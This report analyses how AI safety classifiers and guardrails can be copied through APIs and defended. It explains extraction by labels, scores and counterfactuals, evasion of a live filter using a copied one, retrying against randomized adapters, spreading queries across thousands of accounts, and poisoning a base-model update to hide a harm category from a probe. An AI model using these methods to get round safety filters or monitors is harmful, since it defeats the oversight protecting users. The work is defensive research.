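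That perfect score rests on only 14 adapters of these two kinds, five of them in the test. Within each kind, the adapters differed mainly in how long Paul had trained them. He trained the normal adapters with a different method from the harmful ones, so the classifier could have told them apart by method rather than by objective. When he tested it on adapters made in yet another way, it ranked every pair in the wrong order.

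None of these was a guardrail adapter. Someone with a guardrail's file can also learn its categories more directly by running it on test prompts. Reading the weights might still help show that an operator changed something between two versions when it isn't obvious which prompts would reveal the change.

### Keeping only the adapter in trusted hardware

An adapter's small size also makes it easier to protect, because a trusted execution environment could hold its 17 megabytes without the rest of the model. *TEESlice* (2024) describes such a design for neural networks in general. It keeps a public model unchanged on the ordinary graphics processor, trains small private parts called slices separately, and runs only the slices in the trusted hardware. Earlier designs trained the whole model on private data and then chose which layers to shield, so private information could remain in the unshielded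 layers.

The trusted part still has to send vectors to the graphics processor, and it hides them with a one-time pad. To compute Wx without revealing x, it adds a random vector m and sends x + m. The processor returns W(x + m), and the trusted part subtracts Wm to get Wx. For example, if W = 3, x = 5 and m = 11, the processor receives 16 and returns 48, and the trusted part subtracts 33 to get 15. The trusted part also uses Freivalds' algorithm to detect false results. To check that C is the product of two matrices P and Q, it picks a random vector v and compares P(Qv) with Cv, which is much faster than redoing the multiplication.

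The VeilTune results show why the pad matters. If a LoRA adapter ran in trusted hardware but its results went back to the graphics processor unmasked, the owner would see hidden states that depend on the adapter, and hidden states for 32 texts were enough for 99.2% agreement. If the owner could see the input and output of each adapted matrix, they could solve for BA exactly, as described above. The pad works only for linear steps, so the trusted part would also have to handle steps such as attention itself, or reveal their inputs. With adapters in all 32 layers, that could take a lot of traffic and computation.

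A probe or side network looks like a better fit because it only reads from the base and returns a verdict. But if the base runs on hardware that the owner controls, the owner can feed the probe any vector, not just those that come from real text. That removes the main obstacle to recovering the probe from labels, and the 41,000 labels estimated above would then be enough. To prevent this, the trusted part would need to check that each vector came from running the base on a text. These are inferences from the design, and I know of no test of a guardrail protected this way.

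### One base under many guardrails

When many operators build on the same base, what a copier learns about one guardrail helps with the others. The copier needs only one copy of the base and can reuse training code and test prompts. The base's mistakes may carry over too. Judging by Yang and colleagues' match scores, the harmless texts they made to trigger false alarms in Llama Guard did so at least as often in one of the two Aegis guardrails and about 90% as often in the other, so training the adapters had hardly removed those errors. The test covered only false alarms, but an operator would be wise to check whether harmful texts missed by a parent model also get past its descendants.

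A base model protects a probe on its activations as long as the model's weights stay private. *COGNIT-Guard* notes that such a probe is tied to that one model. People outside Google or Anthropic can't compute the activations that those companies' probes read, so they can't use the 4,097 equations. They would have to train a copy on another model, with the handicap that StolenLoRA measured for images.

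### What happens when the base changes?

Operators who build on someone else's model are also affected by its updates. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on public language models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran each probe on an updated version of its model without changing the probe or threshold.

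Of the 18 comparisons, nine mostly involved replacing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly involved updating models that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two sets, so the difference in results doesn't show that one kind of update is safer.

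The false-alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B replaced the original. Updating the instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2 cut the false-alarm rate to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but it also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%.

AUC, a common measure of classifier quality, would have missed all of this. It never moved by more than 0.0058, because it depends only on whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones. Suppose harmless prompts score from 0 to 2, harmful ones from 3 to 5, and the threshold is 2.5. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUC stays perfect, but the system now blocks every harmless prompt that used to score above 1.5.

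The repair is simple if the operator has kept a set of harmless prompts. Scoring them on the new base and resetting the threshold brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, because when Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

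Another test simulated a malicious supplier who knows the probe and trains the update to hide one category of harm from it. This worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without triggering either of two automatic checks. A further check with labelled harmful prompts did flag it. The attack needs the probe's weights, so a supplier without them would first have to extract them.

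Shire and Kim studied probes on public models. They didn't test LoRA guardrails and make no claim about deployed systems. A LoRA adapter depends on the base model at least as closely as a probe does, because training fitted its update BA to particular base weights W₀. It would probably also need rechecking if the base changed.

### Do copies go stale too?

None of these experiments tested copies, so what follows is inference. A perfect copy of the Mistral probe as it behaved on the old base would flag 1.01% of harmless prompts. After the update, the target flags 15.12%, so the two could agree on at most about 86% of harmless prompts. If the update mainly shifted the scores, the copier could remove much of this disagreement by finding the new threshold, which takes about ten queries. If the operator corrected the threshold first, an old copy might need little or no repair.

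The effect of a base update on a copy also depends on what the copier extracted. Someone who recovered the probe's weights can download the new public base and run the probe on it. If the operator still uses the old probe, this reproduces the target's new behaviour exactly, including any new mistakes. A separate text classifier trained on the target's old answers does not use the base, so it keeps predicting the old filter's answers.

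### Retraining and varying the adapter

An operator can also change the guardrail deliberately to make copies less useful, and adapters are well suited to this because they need little hardware to train and little storage. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs for Llama Guard on one machine with eight graphics processors, and 100 adapters of 17 megabytes each would take 1.7 gigabytes. Krishna and colleagues present independent updates as an advantage of their design, because a company can respond to a new threat without retraining the chatbot.

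Retraining the adapter with the same data and policy would probably make an old copy only partly outdated, because the new adapter should agree with the old one on most prompts. The Fashion-MNIST experiment showed that chance differences in training matter most for unusual inputs. Retraining would therefore help against reconnaissance, where the copier cares about unusual inputs, but do almost nothing against someone who only wants a usable filter. Each new adapter also needs testing before release, which may cost more than training it.

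StolenLoRA tests a defence in which the operator uses two adapters. Wang and colleagues trained them together to be accurate but to give outputs as different as possible, and the system picked one at random for each query. In the bird experiment, with the copier on the same base, the accuracy of copies made with the older, weaker Knockoff Nets method fell from about 71% to 21%. Copies made with the main StolenLoRA method lost only 9.6 percentage points. The operator's own system also lost some accuracy.

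Choosing an adapter at random also lets users get past a safety filter by retrying. If one of two adapters blocks a harmful prompt and the other allows it, the prompt gets through half the time, and a user who sends it five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could avoid this by assigning each account a single adapter. A copy made through one account would then predict the filter less reliably on another, but a copier who only wants to predict the filter on their own account would again have a single fixed target.

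## Which defences raise the cost of copying through an API?

The most useful defences for a safety classifier are hiding its scores, revealing nothing about how close a text came to the decision boundary, and watching for accounts that trigger unusually many blocks. Each makes copying slower or more expensive, but not impossible. Deliberately wrong answers are unsuitable for a safety filter because each one is also a moderation error. Watermarks and fingerprints can help prove that a model is a copy, but only after someone has made it. These judgments are based on experiments with image classifiers, text generators and small linear models, not deployed guardrails.

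### Hiding or rounding the score

A system that only blocks or allows text can hide its scores with little loss, but customers of a moderation API use the scores to set their own thresholds. Rounding the scores is a compromise, and counting the bits each rounded score reveals gives an idea of how much rounding can hinder copying.

By the earlier calculation, recovering a linear classifier with 4,096 features takes 4,097 exact scores or about 41,000 labels, which carry at most one bit each. If the API instead returns one of four severity levels, each answer carries at most two bits, so the copier needs at least 20,000 answers, about five times the number of exact scores. A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and carries at most 6.7 bits, so the copier needs at least 6,100 rounded scores, about one and a half times the number of exact scores.

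These counts apply to recovering weights. Someone who only wants to predict labels may need far fewer answers, as the copies of the movie-review classifier showed.

### What each kind of answer gives away

Some services return a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets the opposite answer, along with a label or score. For example, a lender's system might tell a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. A guardrail would do something similar if it suggested an acceptable rewording of a blocked prompt.

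Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, measured how much counterfactuals help someone copy linear classifiers for seven tasks. The task closest to content moderation was detecting toxic comments, which a frozen language model had converted into lists of 384 numbers. One copier sent random queries and saw only labels, while another also saw the counterfactual, which is the nearest point on the other side of the classifier's boundary. To reach 98% agreement with the toxicity classifier, the first copier needed about 200 times as many queries as the second. For the sports news classifier, it needed about five times as many.

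The paper's abstract presents the 200-fold gap as a gain over ActiveThief, a published label-only attack that chooses its queries adaptively. However, the results include ActiveThief for only one task, predicting income. After 1,000 queries on that task, the copy disagreed with the target on 2.4% of inputs with random queries, 0.6% with ActiveThief and 0.1% with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals therefore give a real advantage over a competent label-only attack, but probably one much smaller than 200-fold.

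The experiment also understates the leak. The classifier in the earlier example blocks when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above 0. If the copier submits (1, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0.5). The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the difference between the two points, (1, −0.5), has the same direction as the weights (2, −1). The boundary passes through (0, 0.5), which fixes the constant. One query therefore recovers the entire boundary, and the same geometry works with any number of features. Gaikwad instead trained an ordinary classifier on the counterfactuals, which took many more queries.

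Gaikwad didn't test scores, but the earlier calculations allow a comparison for a linear classifier with 4,096 features if the copier can submit any feature vector.

| Answer to each query | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Label only | About 41,000 |
| Exact score | 4,097 |
| Nearest opposite example | 1 |

A guardrail would suggest a reworded text, which would rarely be the exact nearest point, so it would reveal less than the last row implies. The copier would still get two similar texts on opposite sides of the boundary without having to search for them.

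### Declining to answer near the boundary

A classifier can also withhold its label, for instance by replying that a text needs human review. These replies carry no information about the decision boundary if the classifier chooses the texts at random, but they identify borderline texts if it chooses those closest to the threshold.

Gaikwad calculates that, on inputs where labels alone narrow down the boundary slowly, copying a classifier with d features to within an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε queries with random reviews and d log(1/ε) with reviews near the boundary. For 4,096 features and an error of one in a thousand, that is about 4 million queries compared with 41,000. The gap closes for linear classifiers on well-behaved inputs, because a copier who can choose the inputs can then search efficiently with labels alone.

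Reviewing borderline texts helps against an attacker who already knows the boundary and wants a text accepted just inside it. In Gaikwad's simulation, such an attacker always succeeded within 50 tries when the filter reviewed a random 30% of texts, and never succeeded when it reviewed everything near the boundary. However, the review zone extended to the 90th percentile of distances from the boundary in the test pool, so the filter declined to judge about 90% of those inputs, and few operators could review that many.

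An operator who sends uncertain cases to a slower second model may reveal which cases are uncertain. If clear cases take 50 milliseconds and uncertain ones take a second, a user can infer from the delay that a prompt is borderline, just as they could from a review notice. Returning every verdict after the same delay would hide the difference but slow down ordinary requests. This is an inference from Gaikwad's result, which doesn't cover timing.

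### Adding noise to the scores

An operator can add noise to the scores it returns to make them less useful for training. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the raw score of each class for accounts that a detector has flagged, while other customers get normal answers. It scales the noise to the model's median margin, the typical gap between its top two raw scores, so that an operator can aim for a chosen loss of accuracy on different models.

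With two labels, the chance that the noise changes the label is

Φ(−g / (√2 σ)),

where g is the gap between the two raw scores, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is half the median gap, the noise changes the label of a typical input about 8% of the time. For an input whose gap is a tenth of the median, it does so about 44% of the time. The borderline inputs, which matter most for reconnaissance, therefore get the least reliable answers.

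The main test targeted an image classifier with 100 classes. Wang and colleagues set the noise to preserve about three quarters of the classifier's accuracy, which fell from 64.0% to 47.2%. A copy with the same architecture reached 50.2% when trained on the noisy scores, compared with 61.0% on clean ones. The copy trained on noisy scores was slightly more accurate than the noisy service because training on many images averages out some of the noise.

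Copying a language model gave a similar result. The target answered multiple-choice questions, and the copiers started from smaller models that could already answer many of them. Without noise, 12,042 queries raised the accuracy of the three copies by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. At the strong noise setting, the smallest copy still gained 2.3 points, but the other two were slightly less accurate than before the attack.

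### How many repeats average out the noise?

If the API adds fresh noise to the scores for each query, a copier can send the same input several times and average the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of repeats, so 16 repeats reduce the typical error to a quarter. The table shows how averaging affected copies of the image classifier. In these runs, the copy made without noise reached 60.5%.

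| Queries per picture | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

Averaging four to eight repeats of each query gave a usable copy, and averaging sixteen removed almost all of the defence's effect. Sixteen repeats for each of 25,000 pictures comes to 400,000 queries. Wang and colleagues prove that no method can recover the clean scores of a single input with fewer repeats than this kind of averaging needs. They don't claim the same for copying a whole model, because a copier can also combine information from different inputs.

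The operator can prevent simple averaging by deriving the noise from the input, so that the same picture always gets the same noisy scores. With this defence, sixteen repeats left the copy at 50.3%. A copier would instead have to submit slightly different versions of each input. This is easy with text because a paraphrase usually keeps the meaning, although it may change the true score.

The method can also be used when the API returns only labels, by flipping some of them. One query per picture produced a copy with 44.9% accuracy. Taking the majority label over 64 queries per picture raised this to 56.0%, still below the 60.5% reached with clean labels. Repeated queries therefore remove less of the noise when the copier sees only labels, but honest users also get some wrong labels.

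### Why a safety filter can't afford false answers

A wrong label does more harm in a safety filter than in an image classifier, because the filter either lets harmful text through or blocks harmless text. At Caliber's strong setting, the noise changed 42.6% of the labels on the image task and 39.1% on the multiple-choice task. Wang and colleagues themselves advise operators not to use it in safety-critical systems.

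Adding even a small rate of random errors to a filter's answers blocks many harmless prompts if the filter normally blocks few. Suppose a filter checks a million prompts and blocks 500, or 0.05%, the rate that Anthropic's newer classifiers reached. If the operator flips 1% of the labels at random, five of those 500 prompts get through and 9,995 harmless prompts get blocked, so the share of blocked prompts rises about 21-fold.

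A copier who submits a selection of prompts, about half of which the filter blocks, would see one wrong label in a hundred. This would hardly affect the copying, because the noise-dependent factor in the earlier bound for random label noise, 1/(1 − 2ρ)², is then only 1.04.

An operator could distort the score while keeping it on the correct side of the threshold. For example, if the true score is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.5, the system might return any number above 0.5. This causes no moderation errors, but the copier can still infer the label from the distorted score. At best, the copier learns only the label, which the operator could achieve more simply by hiding the score.

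The classifier's label is hard to hide because users can see when a request is blocked. Wording each block like the model's own refusals would add errors to a copier's data, unless timing showed which refusals came from the filter. Honest users would also be unsure why the system had declined their request.

### What budget should a defence withstand?

Whether a defence works depends on how many queries the attacker can make, and many published tests allow only one query per prompt. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a test should state the number of distinct prompts, the total number of queries, and what the interface lets the attacker send and see. For a safety filter, the interface details include whether a block comes with a score, a category or an explanation.

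Researchers have retested antidistillation sampling, a defence for text generators that steers the target's choice of words so that its answers make poor training data. In the original evaluation, the copier asked each of 5,231 maths questions once. At one setting, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% and the target's by about 20%.

Libon and colleagues first removed repeated characters, lines and phrases from the answers before training. This took no extra queries and recovered much of the lost accuracy. At the three mildest settings they examined, they doubled the number of queries so that the copier could ask again after a wrong answer, and this restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Letting the copier choose the first word of each answer added about five more percentage points.

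To set a fair limit, they propose the matched-utility budget. It gives the attacker as many queries as an honest customer would need to get correct answers despite the defence:

query budget = number of distinct prompts × average tries per correct answer.

Suppose a copier has 1,000 prompts, and the defence leaves each answer correct with probability 0.8. An honest customer needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average to get a correct answer, so the copier's budget is 1,250 queries. If a stronger defence leaves only half the answers correct, the average is two tries and the budget is 2,000 queries. A defence that makes the service worse for customers therefore has to withstand a larger attack.

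The average has to be taken over the number of tries each prompt needs. If half the prompts always get a correct answer and the other half get one a quarter of the time, customers need (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 tries on average. Dividing 1 by the overall accuracy of 62.5% would give only 1.6.

At the stronger of the defence settings that left the target at least 70% accurate, the matched-utility budget restored almost all of the copy's accuracy. Libon and colleagues estimated this by interpolating between fixed budgets, and they counted only questions that the target got right within 16 tries. The true budget would be somewhat larger, which would make the defence look even weaker.

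The matched-utility budget needs adjusting for safety filters, because a customer whose harmless question gets blocked knows the block was a mistake and can try again, while a copier often doesn't know which labels are mistakes. If a filter gives random wrong answers 5% of the time, an honest customer needs about 1.05 tries per prompt, so the matched-utility budget for 1,000 prompts is about 1,050 queries. A copier who asked every question three times and took the majority label would use 3,000 queries and reduce the share of wrong labels from 5% to 0.7%. A fair test of such a filter would include both budgets.

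### Do defences hold across different attacks?

A defence that works against one copying method may do nothing against another. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* tested three defences, all of which alter a text generator's replies, against three attacks that used 1,000 queries each. SeqKD trains a copy on replies to a fixed set of existing prompts. QEDKS writes its own prompts and follow-up questions. SODA trains the copy to prefer the target's replies over its own. The table shows how each defence changed the copy's accuracy on general tasks, in percentage points.

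| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had an effect of more than about one point. The benchmark doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so most of the other differences could be due to chance.

More queries didn't reliably help the copier. When the SeqKD budget rose from 100 to 10,000 queries, the similarity between the copy's replies and the target's fell from 0.343 to 0.139, and the copy repeated itself much more. This looks like a training problem that a determined copier could fix, so it gives an operator little reassurance. But a test at a single query budget can overstate or understate how well copying works.

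These three defences work by changing the wording of a reply, so they do not apply directly to a safety classifier, which returns only a label. They could apply to a guardrail that also explains its verdicts.

### Watching the pattern of queries

An operator can leave the model's answers unchanged and look for customers who seem to be copying the model. PRADA, a detector from 2019, takes this approach.

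1. It keeps each customer's past queries, grouped by the label they received.
2. For every new query, it measures the distance to earlier queries with the same label.
3. It checks whether these distances follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, as those of ordinary customers tend to.
4. It raises an alarm if the distribution departs too far from that shape.

The idea is that artificial queries are spaced unnaturally. For example, a copier who makes many small changes to one prompt adds a cluster of very short distances between queries. SEAT, a later detector, uses a trained model to recognise suspiciously similar queries. A third detector, MMD, compares a batch of queries as a whole with ordinary traffic.

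The same benchmark tested all three on batches of 50 queries.

| Traffic | Batches | Flagged by MMD | Flagged by PRADA | Flagged by SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD (existing prompts) | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| QEDKS (generated prompts) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch of generated prompts but almost no batches of existing prompts, most of which came from real conversations. PRADA flagged one of the four ordinary batches and one of the 40 attack batches. Four ordinary batches are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 20% of ordinary batches would still have a 41% chance of flagging none of the four.

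Sun and colleagues report that their method for copying language-model judges also remained effective against anomaly detection. They tried to avoid unusual query distributions and excessive repetition, and they took their questions from public instruction datasets, so their traffic probably looked much like ordinary grading work.

Copying a safety filter may be easier to spot, because a copier needs many blocked prompts and ordinary customers trigger very few. At a block rate of 0.05%, an ordinary account that sends 1,000 prompts would average 0.5 blocks. If half of a copier's 1,000 prompts were blocked, that account would have 500. Counting blocks per account doesn't require modelling how the queries are spaced. However, safety researchers also trigger many blocks, and so can a business that sends its users' prompts through one account. The signal is weakest for a moderation API, whose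 customers routinely submit harmful text.

### Many accounts

Limits on each account work only if accounts are hard to get. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three competing laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Gaikwad. OpenAI alleged the same month that the Chinese company DeepSeek had routed queries through third parties to avoid detection, according to Libon and colleagues. Both reports concern attempts to reproduce the abilities of general models, not safety classifiers.

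They still indicate what a well-funded copier can do. Anthropic's figures give an average of about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, 62 accounts could collect the 41,000 labels estimated for a linear probe. If half of those prompts were blocked, each account would have more than 300 blocks, which an operator could easily notice. To stay below five blocks per account, the copier would need more than 4,000 accounts. A limit on blocks therefore raises the cost of copying considerably more than a limit on queries does.

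Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that detectors such as PRADA judge each account separately, so a copier can spread queries until every account looks harmless. They propose controlling the random seeds that a generator uses to produce its replies. In the simplest version, every account's first request uses the same seed, every account's second request uses another, and so on. A customer with one account still gets replies as varied as before, while a copier with 50 accounts gets the same replies 50 times over. In theory, a copy trained on 50,000 requests spread across those accounts then learns no more than it would from 1,000, and the bound on its error is about seven times as large as without the defence.

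This wouldn't protect a classifier that always gives the same label to the same text, because there is no randomness to share. It might help slightly when a filter judges the model's answers, since a copier would see fewer different answers. The principle also applies to noise. If an operator derives noise from the input alone, as in the second version of Caliber, repeating a query from another account gives the same noisy score.

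The operator can link accounts that look harmless separately only by comparing them, for instance by payment details, network addresses or similar prompts. Anthropic's response to the 2026 campaigns included fingerprinting the behaviour of its API traffic. Such checks also help against copiers who send natural prompts, which the benchmark's query detectors missed.

### Changing the boundary over time

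Retraining a classifier or moving its threshold makes answers collected earlier less reliable, but there is little evidence on how much this helps. Gaikwad analysed only fixed rules for answering queries, and reports having "evidence in neither direction" on whether rules that change over time would do better. The discussion that follows is therefore based on reasoning rather than measurements.

Two versions of a filter that enforce the same policy should differ mainly on borderline texts, as with retrained adapters. If an update changes 2% of the labels, someone who has collected 30,000 labels still has 29,400 correct ones and can build a new copy from the old one.

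Copiers can also detect an update with few queries. If a new version changes 10% of borderline verdicts, a copier who resubmits 100 borderline prompts is almost certain to see at least one change. The repeated prompts might help the operator identify the copier's account.

Frequent updates also carry a risk. Every version has its own gaps, and a user can retry a harmful prompt on each new version until one lets it through. If each of twelve monthly versions independently missed a given prompt with probability 10%, at least one would miss it with probability 72%. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower. Choosing between versions at random creates the same problem within minutes, as with the pair of diversified adapters discussed earlier.

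### Proving that a model is a copy

Watermarks and fingerprints give the operator evidence to use after finding a suspicious model, but they don't make copying harder. They may deter a company that plans to sell a copy. A watermark is a signal the operator adds to its answers, hoping a copy will inherit it, while a fingerprint relies on behaviour the target already has.

Watermarks for text generators performed poorly in the benchmark. One method, Radioactivity, produces a p-value, the chance of seeing so strong a signal in a model that never learned from marked text. With QEDKS, the p-value was about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the copy trained on marked text and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for a copy trained on unmarked text. Either value would look like overwhelming evidence of training on marked text. With SODA, the copy trained on unmarked text showed the stronger signal. An operator relying on this test could accuse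 someone who had never used its marked text.

The fingerprint test, DuFFin, compared models' answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the target's. The three copies gave the same answer as the target 25%, 25% and 47% of the time, while four models that weren't copies did so 28% to 71% of the time. Choosing the model with the higher agreement would have picked the copy in only 2 of 12 pairings of a copy with a non-copy. The comparison was hard because the model with 71% agreement came from the same series as the target. Real disputes are likely to involve related models too, because many developers build on the same base models.

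A safety classifier doesn't produce text that could carry a watermark in its wording. Its operator could instead plant unusual labels on a few secret inputs, known as a trigger set, and check whether a suspected copy repeats them. The copy can learn these labels only if the copier queries those inputs or similar ones. Because each planted label is a deliberate error, the operator would have to block harmless texts rather than allow harmful ones, which limits the damage to a few false alarms.

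An operator can avoid that drawback by using the filter's existing mistakes to identify copies. Suppose the operator knows of 20 harmless texts that its filter wrongly blocks, and independently developed filters block each of them 5% of the time. If a suspected copy blocks 10 of the 20, the chance of a coincidence is about one in 90 million. This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but filters trained on the same public data or built from the same parent model may share many of them. The operator would need to test several such filters before treating the match as proof of copying.

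Fingerprints are mainly useful against theft. Someone who copies a classifier for reconnaissance has no reason to sell or publish the copy, so the operator may never have a model to test for the fingerprint.

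## Does a safety classifier need to stay secret?

A secret classifier is harder to attack than a public one, but secrecy is weak as the main defence because users can gradually learn the classifier's decisions and the operator can't quickly replace them. Secrecy also keeps honest users from learning how to avoid mistaken blocks, and it means outside auditors have to send much the same queries as someone copying the classifier. The record of what users have tried is the information most clearly worth hiding.

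### What the operator loses to a copy

People who search for a gap in a live filter leave evidence. Suppose one in 500 rewordings of a harmful request gets through. An attacker who tries them on the live system will, on average, need 500 attempts and leave 499 blocks in the operator's log. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test rewordings on the copy and submit only those it allows. If half of these also pass the real filter, the attacker needs two submissions on average and triggers one block. An operator who would notice 499 blocks could easily overlook one, and so lose the chance to suspend the account or retrain the filter on the attempts.

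The operator is most likely to notice the copying while the copier is collecting labels. After that, the copier can use the copy to search for inputs that evade the classifier any number of times, and can share it with people who have never sent the operator a query.

Getting harmful text past a filter doesn't always require a copy, so even perfect secrecy about the classifier wouldn't prevent it.

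Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work that out. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they say gives a false sense of security.

### A filter has no key to change

This objection goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second requires that a cipher system not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The third requires, among other things, that the key be easy to change. Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that a cipher's security should depend only on the choice of key, and that designers should consider everything else public.

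A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and almost any key chosen at random will work. If an enemy captures the machine, its owner picks a new key and keeps the same design.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It tells researchers to assume that attackers know how a defence works, and allows a small secret only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it. A classifier's weights meet neither condition well. The operator can't replace them with random numbers but has to train and test a new set, and a new filter with the same policy will treat most texts as the old one did. Queries may never reveal the exact weights, but they necessarily reveal the filter's decisions.

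Researchers have tried making classifiers depend on a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each input with the key before classifying it, but notes that an attacker who saw the transformed input could easily discover the key. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), changing the key means retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds different keys into different networks, so that an input altered to fool one network shouldn't fool another. *Sitatapatra* doesn't protect a network from an attacker who can observe its inputs and outputs.

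Publishing a safety classifier makes its errors easier to find, whereas a good cipher is no weaker when its design is public. Hall and colleagues make a related point about the measures that AI systems optimise, which people game once they know that decisions depend on them. The researchers know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful merely because its full details are public.

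Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a test of how much a filter relies on secrecy, though it doesn't guarantee that a public filter will work as well as a secret one. An operator could give one group of testers the weights and another only ordinary access. If the filter stopped 95% of harmful attempts by the group with ordinary access but only 60% by the group with the weights, 35 percentage points of its protection would depend on secrecy.

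### Users who have to guess

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar question about lenders, whose applicants change their behaviour to get a loan. Results in this field, called strategic classification, conflict. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures what an operator loses by publishing its rule, assuming that users can't game a hidden one. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) assumes that users will learn a hidden rule anyway, but imperfectly. It cites a German campaign that collected people's credit data to reconstruct the secret scoring formula of the company SCHUFA.

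Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

POP = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the real rule, f̂ is the users' guess at it, and err is the operator's error rate when users adapt to the second rule in the brackets. A positive price means that the operator would have made fewer errors by publishing f.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone whose true score is above 5, and applicants can raise their apparent score by just under 2 points. The lender sets the bar at 7. If applicants know this, everyone above 5 reaches the bar and nobody else does. If they think the bar is 6.9, they raise their scores only to 6.9, and the lender turns away every applicant with a true score between 5 and 7. A guess of 7.1 would do much less harm, since only those between 5 and 5.1 would be turned away.

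Secrecy can also help the operator when users' wrong guesses happen to cancel the operator's mistakes. In an experiment with loan data, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could disproportionately harm applicants with few social connections, who have less to learn from.

Whether a safety filter should stay secret depends on who is trying to guess its rule. A nurse who rewords a question about drug doses to make its purpose clear helps the filter decide correctly, but an attacker may reword a request to disguise it. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) similarly finds that operators who choose their rule partly at random do better to hide the random choices from pure adversaries but reveal them to users whose interests partly match their own. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers users who respond to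 a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. In one of its results, hiding the rule multiplies the bound on the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ sets the weighting, so the bound is ten times larger when γ = 0.9.

None of these models describes a language filter, but together they support telling users what the policy forbids and withholding information that only an attacker would need.

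### Releasing a guardrail on purpose

The general case for releasing a guardrail model comes from computer security. Hall and colleagues describe how that field came to rely on outsiders who look for flaws, report them, and publish them so other designers can learn from them. Hiding a system doesn't remove its flaws or stop an attacker from finding them first. Outsiders usually tell the developer privately, then publish after a delay that leaves time for a repair.

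Open guardrails have already brought some of these benefits. Outsiders have adapted Llama Guard to new categories, made a smaller version of it, and found harmless texts that it flags.

Openness helps only if people study the released model and the developer acts on what they find. Classifiers are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct one faulty line, but retraining a classifier to close one gap may open others, and operators who downloaded the old weights have to replace them. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security in how hard its vulnerabilities are to fix. The case for release is therefore stronger for a general hate-speech filter than for a filter against weapons development, where a single gap could do much more harm.

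### Auditors need the same access

Auditors and people doing reconnaissance both want to know where a filter goes wrong. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. That averages about a million per service, 24 times the 41,000 labels estimated earlier for copying a linear probe.

They tested hate-speech detection in English on four public datasets, using samples of 7,800 to 50,000 texts. The table shows two of these. Civil Comments contains mostly explicit abuse in fairly long comments, while ToxiGen contains machine-written text whose hatred is often implied.

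| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

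(OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the paper's accuracy of 70.3% implies that the service missed about 54%.)

Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 labeled harmless. Some of these labels may be wrong. Two of the researchers reread a sample of supposed false alarms and judged that 2% to 13% of them, depending on the service, were hateful.

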